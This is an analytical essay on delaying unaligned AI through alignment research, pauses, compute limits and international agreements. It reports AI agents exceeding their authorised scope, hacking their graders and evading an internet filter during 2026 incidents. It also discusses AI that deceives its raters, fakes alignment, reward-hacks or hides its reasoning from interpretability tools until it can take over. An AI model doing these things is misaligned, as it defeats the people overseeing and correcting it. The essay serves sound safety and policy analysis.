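So far the model has had one developer. With several, unaligned AI is first deployed when one of them runs out of patience. Suppose three developers tolerate lags of twelve months, six months and one month. If a is 6 and research removes nothing, the third deploys unaligned AI after two months, even though the other two would wait longer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old, and not every careless programme in it matters equally. The date unaligned AI arrives depends on the least careful developer among those able to build a dangerous system, so programmes without enough computing power don't affect it.

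Cheaper alignment has an advantage over voluntary waiting because a published method also reduces the lag for careless developers. If research removes five months of lag a year, a developer that tolerates only one month holds out for a year instead of two months before deploying unaligned AI. But the developer still has to use the method. One that thinks the danger is imaginary may not bother even when alignment adds almost no lag, and someone who wants a system with harmful aims won't.

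*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize but share the danger. Each considers only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. If one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when every laboratory races. Raising the share of compute that each spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers that chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on research speed lowers it to 4.1%.

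These percentages come from an illustrative scenario, and the comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. Gan assumes that spending five times as much compute on safety makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. A breakthrough that made alignment cheap would have a larger effect. The model also fixes the amount of safety work in advance, so it cannot show whether developers would choose a cheaper aligned system if one became available.

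Carelessness may also be less profitable than these models assume. *Want to win the AGI race?* predicts that society will react to powerful AI so intensely that even clumsy measures will obstruct deployment, unless a developer has a convincing solution to alignment. It compares this reaction to the covid lockdowns. If so, the aligned system could reach the market first, and the careless developer would gain nothing by skipping alignment work. But the public can only obstruct what it knows about, so this pressure is weaker on secret projects and on systems that a company uses internally.

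### Cheap methods that hide misalignment

A cheaper alignment method can also lead a developer to unknowingly deploy an unaligned system, if the method is cheaper because it gets the system to pass the tests without changing the system's aims.

Buck Shlegeris describes how this could happen when unaided people judge a system's actions. Their feedback does not select for good actions when they cannot tell whether an action is good, and it selects for systems that deceive them when they are wrong. Even perfect feedback might not expose a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. He expects the best methods to keep using human feedback, but to add AI assistance for the people who give it and a team that searches for situations in which the system behaves badly. Both additions raise costs, and a developer that cares mainly about price could leave them out.

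In the comments, Sam Marks gives a small worked example of the trade-off, which he devised with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model can draw on three abilities, which make its answers truthful, persuasive, or both. Its judges can measure only persuasiveness. If the purely persuasive ability scores highest, training shifts all the weight to it and the truthfulness of the answers drops to zero. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged, generate many answers and keep the most persuasive. This preserves some truthfulness, because the original model's persuasive answers also tend to be truthful. But the number of answers needed to match the trained model's score grows exponentially with the square of the purely persuasive ability's strength, so this method may take too much compute to be practical.

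Marks did not put much weight on the example as a description of real training. Christiano replied that the conflict comes from a constraint built into the example, because the model cannot increase truthfulness and persuasiveness at the same time. Shlegeris also cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training and selection gave similar results on a stricter measure of quality. So it remains unclear whether the cheaper method is worse in practice. If it is, the developer deploys the unaligned system as soon as it passes the alignment tests, without waiting for the lag to reach any limit, and the cheaper method makes this happen sooner.

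Cheap alignment methods may also speed up AI as a whole, because they make products easier to sell. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use, and that others would not necessarily have done this soon anyway. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the commenter said, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own version was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped substantially with the original team. In the post, Christiano defends the work by arguing that researchers can hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before they have put basic solutions in place. Both points can be true. In the model, raising b from 0 to 3 postpones unaligned AI by a year, but if the same work brings every level of capability forward by six months, the net delay is only six months.

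### Methods that fail abruptly

The model assumes that the cost of alignment rises steadily, but Alfour argued in his debate with Christiano that it might not. He expected methods to fail when systems begin to represent knowledge or values in a qualitatively different way, and he thought researchers were bad at predicting when this would happen.

One of Alfour's examples concerns interpretability, the study of what an AI's internal activity means. Interpretability tools examine the inside of the AI, so if it learns to keep notes on the internet, part of its reasoning moves to a place they don't examine, and perhaps nobody notices. More generally, Alfour did not think that good behaviour in the laboratory is much evidence about a system that learns and acts in the real world. In the model, the failure of a method would make the lag jump. With a = 6, b = 5 and M = 6, the lag is two months after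 two years. If a method then fails and adds four months, the developer reaches its limit at once, four years earlier than planned.

Christiano asked why models would change how they represent information at about the same time as they become capable of catastrophe. If such changes happen often, researchers can study them in weaker models. If the change happens only once, Alfour would have to explain why and when. Researchers could, for example, train a harmless model not to think about some topic and check whether it learns to think about it in a form the tools miss. They could also put a model under a deliberately weak overseer and see whether it behaves well until it can disable the overseer, then cheats.

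He was almost certain that researchers could use this approach to study reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later, he put the chance at more than 50%, assuming the problem arises. Alfour answered that the changes would be dangerous even if they didn't coincide with catastrophe, as long as they came too late for researchers to study them properly. He also expected companies to dismiss laboratory failures as irrelevant to the systems they had already deployed.

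By the end, the two disagreed mainly about a different kind of failure. Alfour feared that well-aligned models would become parts of larger systems of tools, stored notes and other models, and that nobody would have aligned the behaviour of the whole system. He compared this to human culture, which has led people to pursue things quite different from what evolution selected for. Christiano agreed that such a system could in principle disempower humanity without any single model representing that goal. But he thought that by the time this problem became severe, AI systems would be much better than people at reasoning about it, and that the urgent task was to align those systems first.

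Christiano also saw a gap in his own proposal. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing and human raters then correct them, so a method might work well up to roughly human ability and fail only beyond it. Experiments with weak overseers could miss this failure, because even a modest model has learned from its training text what a human overseer would notice.

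## How long developers and governments can hold back

Developers can also postpone unaligned AI by waiting, which requires no progress on alignment. How long they can wait depends mainly on who else is building the same kind of AI. A single company can hold back for roughly as long as it is ahead of its rivals. A government can make all its companies wait, but competition from other countries still limits how long. An agreement among countries removes that limit for as long as they keep to it.

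### Pauses, slowdowns and limits on compute

A pause stops an activity until some date or condition is met, and it delays unaligned AI by at most its own length. In a slowdown, the activity continues at a lower speed, so the delay grows for as long as the slowdown lasts. If a developer is T months away from a dangerous system and starts working s times more slowly, it needs s × T months, and the delay is (s − 1) × T. For example, working at half speed on a system that is a year away adds a year.

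A limit on compute restricts how much computing power a developer may use for some purpose, but its effect on the speed of AI development is hard to predict. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* objected to calling such limits a pause, because developers would still make progress by spreading training over many sites and improving efficiency. The commenter guessed that a strictly enforced limit would slow AI development by a factor of two to four, and doubted that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years.

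In 2026 "pacing" became the usual word for all of these measures, though people who support it may disagree about whether anything should stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines it as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He excludes a halt to training and asks only that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, would start pacing only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then move staff and compute from the risky work to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI.

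### Four ways to pace a developer

AI Futures Project proposes four measures that the US government could impose on American companies. The simplest is a pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. AI Futures Project thinks this would need almost no preparation but treats it as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data for later, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

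Training could resume at a low level if companies had to reserve minimum shares of their compute for other uses. In the project's example, a company spends at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions. If it used its safety compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But the company might keep its most advanced code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

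*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a model that can estimate the delay from these shares. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. AI Futures Project estimates that this period lasts 18 months at full speed. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, its total compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute.

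Cutting the capability share from 50% to 5% then makes research about 3.2 times slower for the same model and total compute. Growth in compute offsets part of the slowdown, so the transition takes about 33 months, a delay of 15 months. If the safety research also helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, as AI Futures Project assumes, the transition takes about 28 months, a delay of 10 months. These figures depend on Gan's parameters, which are judgements rather than measurements.

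Nearly all of the delay comes early. When the company in the 15-month case is halfway between the two milestones on Gan's capability scale, it is already 14 months late. AI Futures Project criticizes fixed compute shares for this reason. It would prefer to gain the time late in the transition, when advancing is more dangerous and AI systems are better able to help with alignment.

Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones. It would have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that it will might accept the rule. The public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, the reverse of the usual order. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research.

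AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best option if done well, but the hardest to carry out. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a monthly maximum. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient. The assessors would have to be accurate and withstand pressure from the companies. A hostile government could also use their estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule about compute.

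In AI Futures Project's example, the assessors estimate a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and think the limit could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies and an 18-month transition, that allows each company a risk of roughly 1% a month. If the limit stretched the transition to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

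A limit on risk also makes the length of the delay uncertain. Gan sets a limit that causes a one-year delay if safety research is as productive as expected. The same limit causes a delay of 25 months if the research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that cannot accept more than a year's delay might therefore have to abandon its risk limit partway through. With fixed compute shares, lower productivity changes the risk instead of the dates.

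AI Futures Project suggests starting with a pause, then moving to either compute shares or the older-model rule, and eventually to the risk limit. The team is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time the Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether to begin now. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

### The lead of one company

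In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research estimates how much time there would be for work on misalignment at four levels of political will. At the highest level, an international agreement allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. At the next, the US government makes a longer American lead a national security priority, which gives one to three years. If the government does little but the leading company is worried, the company can use much of its lead of two to nine months for this work. At the lowest level, even the leading company does not take the problem very seriously, and a small group of worried employees has to work on it without a slowdown.

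A company that is ahead can slow down to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A company can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it. It might do so because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if others will take that risk, or because it hopes others will follow its example. It could then put more resources into safety research that everyone can use. But its rivals would carry on, so dropping out delays unaligned AI only if the company would otherwise have been first to build it, and only until the next company builds it.

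The public record suggests that leads are short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 7 September, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* ranked it joint first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 points each. Astra's share of first place lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led with 58 points. Xiaomi reported 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). That was about 7 points below the top score of two weeks earlier, though points on this index do not convert directly into months.

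Rankings of released models can understate a lead, because companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which the company held back from February to June 2026, gives a better idea of the lead's size. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His estimate makes his company look good, but it is consistent with Greenblatt's range of two to nine months.

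A company may also be unwilling to use its lead to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as adopting safety practices that rivals then copy to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the strategy leads others to race to superintelligence too, and that this is not worth it if the practices they copy are inadequate.

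In his 2022 debate with Alfour, Christiano expected concern about the risks to cause three to six months of delay if the risks looked significant but subtle. In his median scenario among those that end badly, he expected one to two years. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons. Alfour agreed with these estimates and thought much of the delay would come from the leading companies' own concern. They disagreed more about how much of total investment would go to alignment. Christiano expected 5 to 50%, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5%. Alfour added that it is hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident.

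Christiano's estimates depended on alarming evidence appearing in time, such as a test in which an AI's attempt to seize control seemed to have a real chance of success, or a model that behaved well until it could disable its overseer. He thought such evidence would persuade the leading companies. Alfour expected companies to dismiss laboratory failures, and he also thought that an AI in the real world would not misbehave until it had enough power to succeed.

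### What companies stopped in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test this disagreement. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident did little economic damage, but it was the kind of warning Alfour did not expect.

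In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

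OpenAI paused a second time in September, halting training of its top models after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

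Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the decision. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

| Developer | What stopped | What continued | How long |
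|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models | Safety and alignment work, which had priority | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking skills and riskier training environments | Other training and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 | Several weeks |
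| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra | No new date announced |
| Anthropic, from November | Start of pretraining for its next model | Sales of existing models, safety and security work | At least six weeks |

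The training pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, less than the lower of Christiano's two estimates. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay could both last longer, because each depends on a condition. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a six-week delay sets a developer back as much as needing about 37% more compute. So the companies have shown that they will accept a modest lag when they are worried. But they were mostly waiting for better security and control, and nobody knows whether they would wait as long for a better-aligned model.

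Even these lengths overstate the delay if a company would have been idle anyway. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November date and cannot check when pretraining begins. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, weeks before Amodei publicised it on 30 November. Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers saw no gap.

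### The lead of one country

If a government makes all its companies slow down, they no longer have to fear falling behind each other. How long they can hold back then depends on the country's lead over its closest foreign rival. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies advance partly by using American algorithms and training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). If American developers stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

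AI Futures Project concludes that the United States can gain at most about a year unless China also decides to regulate. Later catch-up could erase some of that delay. The estimate also depends on security. American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state's hackers, so racing ahead might simply give China more capable models. If companies improved their security while they slowed their research, the American lead could even grow.

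Anthropic also describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. It says they have world-class talent and are held back mainly by a shortage of compute, which they have partly overcome through loopholes in American export controls. If that is right, tighter controls would slow their progress in catching up, and the United States could delay for longer before they caught up.

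Amodei is somewhat more hopeful. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants restrictions on chip exports and better protection against model theft and distillation.

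If China takes about a year to catch up, the first of Amodei's two years would use up the American lead. The second would require slowing China's progress through export controls or an agreement. Greenblatt's one to three years also depend on the US government working to extend the lead. Fist and Khan recommend extending it to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated research. A reader of their article objected that this could mean accelerating the work that pacing is supposed to restrain. Export controls avoid this problem by slowing China, and better security avoids it by preventing China from copying American work.

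Companies could also try to coordinate without a law. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause related work whenever a model fails. They would notify other developers, who would also pause, and all would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Under Amodei's similar plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he expects some forms of this to be legally difficult without government support. Elon Musk backed the plan but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not remove the dangers of using them internally.

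Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for alignment, safety and security work. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of the length Amodei proposed.

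The true delay would be shorter than the wait in both cases, because the previous model could continue the research in the meantime. It would be close to the full wait only if the previous model was much less useful than the new one. Even so, the longer wait could use up most or all of the year that AI Futures Project thinks the United States can spare.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about other forms of collective restraint, though he is still pessimistic overall. States can already make companies follow common rules, as they do in nuclear power and commercial flight. He argues that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those industries require, and should not proceed until a neutral third party has certified it.

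### The length of an international agreement

If a country's main rival also agrees to slow down, the country's lead no longer limits how long it can delay. AI Futures Project estimates that an agreement could add years and potentially decades. The ten-year postponement in *AI 2040* depends on the United States and China agreeing to a slowdown that each can verify. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

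Even in this slower scenario, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Several companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, and alignment research would continue.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current, safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous kinds of research. The agreement would have no fixed length and would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. This could take more than a decade, or less if alignment turned out to be easy.

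Neither proposal has been tried, so the estimates of years or decades describe what an agreement could achieve if it held. The main obstacle is verifying compliance. Outside auditors may be enough to check a company whose own government is ready to punish it. A state has more resources for cheating and controls its own territory, so AI Futures Project wants checks built into the hardware and networks of data centres. Verification would also require finding or limiting "dark compute", the chips outside the agreement. Without these preparations, the parties might have to shut down most of their AI chips until they could trust each other. They would also need longer to agree on auditors than a single government would need to choose them.

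Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. He also cites precedents for parts of an agreement, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But no world government exists to enforce the rules, and Carlsmith is not sure that anyone should want one, even if it lowered the risk from AI.

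The agreement must also stop dangerous research without stopping the alignment research it is meant to provide time for. A complete ban would be simpler to define but would stop much of that research. If the agreement allows some projects, someone must decide which ones, and that authority creates much of the danger of concentrated power.

### The case for restraint and the objections

Carlsmith argues that opponents of restraint must either deny that there is any realistic case in which humanity needs a significant slowdown to survive, or accept that their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for having the ability to slow down, but a weaker one for slowing down now, because a realistic danger may still be unlikely and a slowdown has downsides of its own.

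A slowdown postpones the benefits of safe AI, and a badly designed one could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Progress may also build up during a period of restraint and then reach a society that has had no chance to adapt. Carlsmith thinks these drawbacks, together with the risks of concentrating power and strengthening authoritarian states, could sometimes outweigh the benefits of slowing down even when a substantial risk of misalignment remains. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for restraint.

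Fist and Khan call a slowdown a drastic step because they take the benefits of AI seriously. But they argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because developers could use the same staff and chips to apply AI in other fields. They also warn that if the dangers became obvious and there was no plan, the public would demand action and politicians might pass something crude, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

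The US government says it will not slow AI development. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Associated Press reported that later in September he promised never to "stifle" AI. The voluntary accord that he and six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit the pace of development. Alberto reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

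Trump's objection is strongest against a slowdown longer than the time China needs to catch up. For a shorter one, AI Futures Project reasonably answers that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. But this works only if the government notices in time and companies can quickly return to full speed. Beijing's suspicion is also understandable, since Amodei calls for both cooperation and tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Those controls let the United States slow down alone for longer, but may make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown, which could last much longer.

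Amodei thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström thinks this gets the burden of proof wrong. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not solve the problem, because the driver cannot see how far away the edge is. If he is right, a delay of known length is worth little, and developers should stop until they can tell which systems are dangerous.

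## How much delay remains after rivals and compute catch up

A developer that pauses for a year may postpone unaligned AI by less than a year. During the pause, the developer can stockpile chips, researchers find better algorithms, and rivals get closer. When the pause ends, the developer can advance faster than before and recover part of the lost time. The net delay is what remains after this catch-up.

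### A twelve-month pause as an illustration

In this hypothetical example, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from computing power and threefold from algorithms. A government bans the training of more capable models for 12 months, but companies keep buying chips and some research continues. During the ban, computing power still grows fivefold, while algorithms improve at half their usual logarithmic rate, or about 1.73-fold (the square root of three).

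At the end of the pause, a developer has about 8.7 times the effective compute it started with, instead of 15 times. It is behind by a factor of 1.73. The formula for the cost lag converts this factor into time:

net delay in months = 12 × ln 1.73 / ln 15 ≈ 2.4

If the developer can use its stored compute at once, it therefore recovers nearly ten of the 12 months.

The 2.4-month delay applies only to systems that the developer would have built about nine and a half months into the pause or later. Earlier systems have to wait until the pause ends, so one due after one month is 11 months late and one due after six months is six months late. A short pause therefore gains the most time if it begins just before the dangerous system would have appeared, which is hard to arrange if nobody knows when that is.

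The result also depends on what continues during the pause:

| Growth of computing power during the pause | Improvement of algorithms | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | None |
| 5-fold | 1.73-fold | 2.4 months |
| 5-fold | None | 4.9 months |
| 2.5-fold | 1.73-fold | 5.5 months |
| None | 1.73-fold | 9.6 months |
| None | None | 12 months |

### Training time, investment and chip supply

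Developers can't turn stored compute into a new system immediately, because training takes time. If a training run lasts four months, the first new system arrives in month 16. A system due in month 12 is four months late, but systems due from about month 14 onwards are still only 2.4 months late.

The delay lasts longer if developers have to increase the size of their training runs step by step. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a very large run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. The post compares two simple models. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without the pause, so the net delay is zero. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the net delay equals the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the actual delay is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. A pause also interrupts the revenue,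 hiring and faster research that better AI normally brings, which makes full catch-up less likely.

Investment may also fall. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will pay for more compute, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. A training pause removes the new products. If investors invest less as a result and computing power grows only 2.5-fold during the year, the net delay rises from 2.4 to 5.5 months. But companies would still earn money from their existing models, so investment might not fall.

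Because data centres take time to build, chips and buildings that companies ordered before a short pause will arrive during it, even if investors have lost interest. Orders they cancel during the pause reduce the supply later, perhaps after training has resumed. The delay could then keep growing after the pause ends.

Governments could also limit chip production or purchases. In the example, stopping all growth in computing power raises the net delay to 9.6 months, four times the delay from a ban on training alone.

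### Catch-up when each advance depends on the last

The example treats ability as a matter of effective compute alone. In Gan's model of the 18 months that follow the Automated Coder, each advance also speeds up the research behind the next one, and a pause postpones the whole sequence. Research capacity doubles every year. If a developer pauses for P months at the start and then returns to full speed, the transition ends after

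months until the end = 12 × log₂(2^(P/12) + 2^1.5 − 1)

| Pause | End of the transition | Net delay | Time from restart to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | None | 18 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

The longer the pause, the larger the share of it that remains as net delay, because a developer can never make up more than the 18 months the transition would have taken. Starting the 12-month pause a year into the transition raises the net delay from 5.2 months to 9.3, because less of the transition remains for the extra compute to speed up. The first advance after a pause is always late by the full length of the pause.

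A developer can also choose not to catch up. After a 12-month pause at the start, it could keep to its original pace using an eighth of its compute instead of the usual half. The net delay would then be the full 12 months, and the developer could use the spare compute for safety research.

### Slower growth of compute

If compute itself grows more slowly, developers have no stockpile of it to use later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures ability by the time horizon, a measure METR developed, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time.

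In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. Algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of compute for experiments. Since both compute and the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

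growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

The model assumes that compute, not human or AI labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out runaway progress driven by software alone, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such progress begins. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With the paper's estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%.

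An illustrative projection uses OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, which implies slower growth from about 2028. In this projection, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

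The evidence for the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If this levelling off is real, the delays grow, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

These dates are outdated, because 2026 data show the time horizon growing faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for tasks completed 80% of the time. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

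If a working month is 167 hours, a 16-hour time horizon is about 3.4 doublings short of a month. AI systems would reach month-long tasks by spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by early 2028 if it doubles every seven. Both dates precede most of the projected slowdown, so under the model the four-year delay largely disappears for this milestone. Harder milestones could still be delayed. The faster trend also casts some doubt on the assumption that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, because Epoch AI has found that training compute has grown steadily. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, or developers may have found improvements that depend less on compute.

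### How quickly a follower closes the gap

How fast a paused leader catches up matters less if a rival has meanwhile deployed an unaligned system. AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time for China was about a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the reasoning behind it into a formula. The follower advances by a units of capability a month through its own research. It also closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month by adopting the leader's methods. If the gap is G when the leader stops, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed,

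catch-up time in months = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Copying contributes less as the gap narrows, so the last part of the catch-up is slow. For a follower six months behind to take 12 months to catch up, copying must supply about 80% of its progress at the start, or 58% if it is eight months behind. Nobody has measured this share. Gan infers it from AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate, so the model can explain that estimate but isn't independent evidence for it.

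In the full model, where the follower's research also speeds up, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate of copying, for example through better security, would lengthen this to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

Estimates of how well a follower can do with less compute differ mainly because they compare different things. CNAS, an American security think tank, estimated from earlier trends that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget could then match the leader's present model in about a year. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts China only three to six months behind, even if the United States has five times as much compute. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and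 uses, and the lag depends on how much compute a single project has. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, barely 1%. China could close part of the gap by putting more of its chips into one project.

These figures are roughly consistent. At 15-fold growth a year, a fivefold disadvantage in compute equals a lag of about seven months, and a lag of three to six months equals a two- to fourfold disadvantage.

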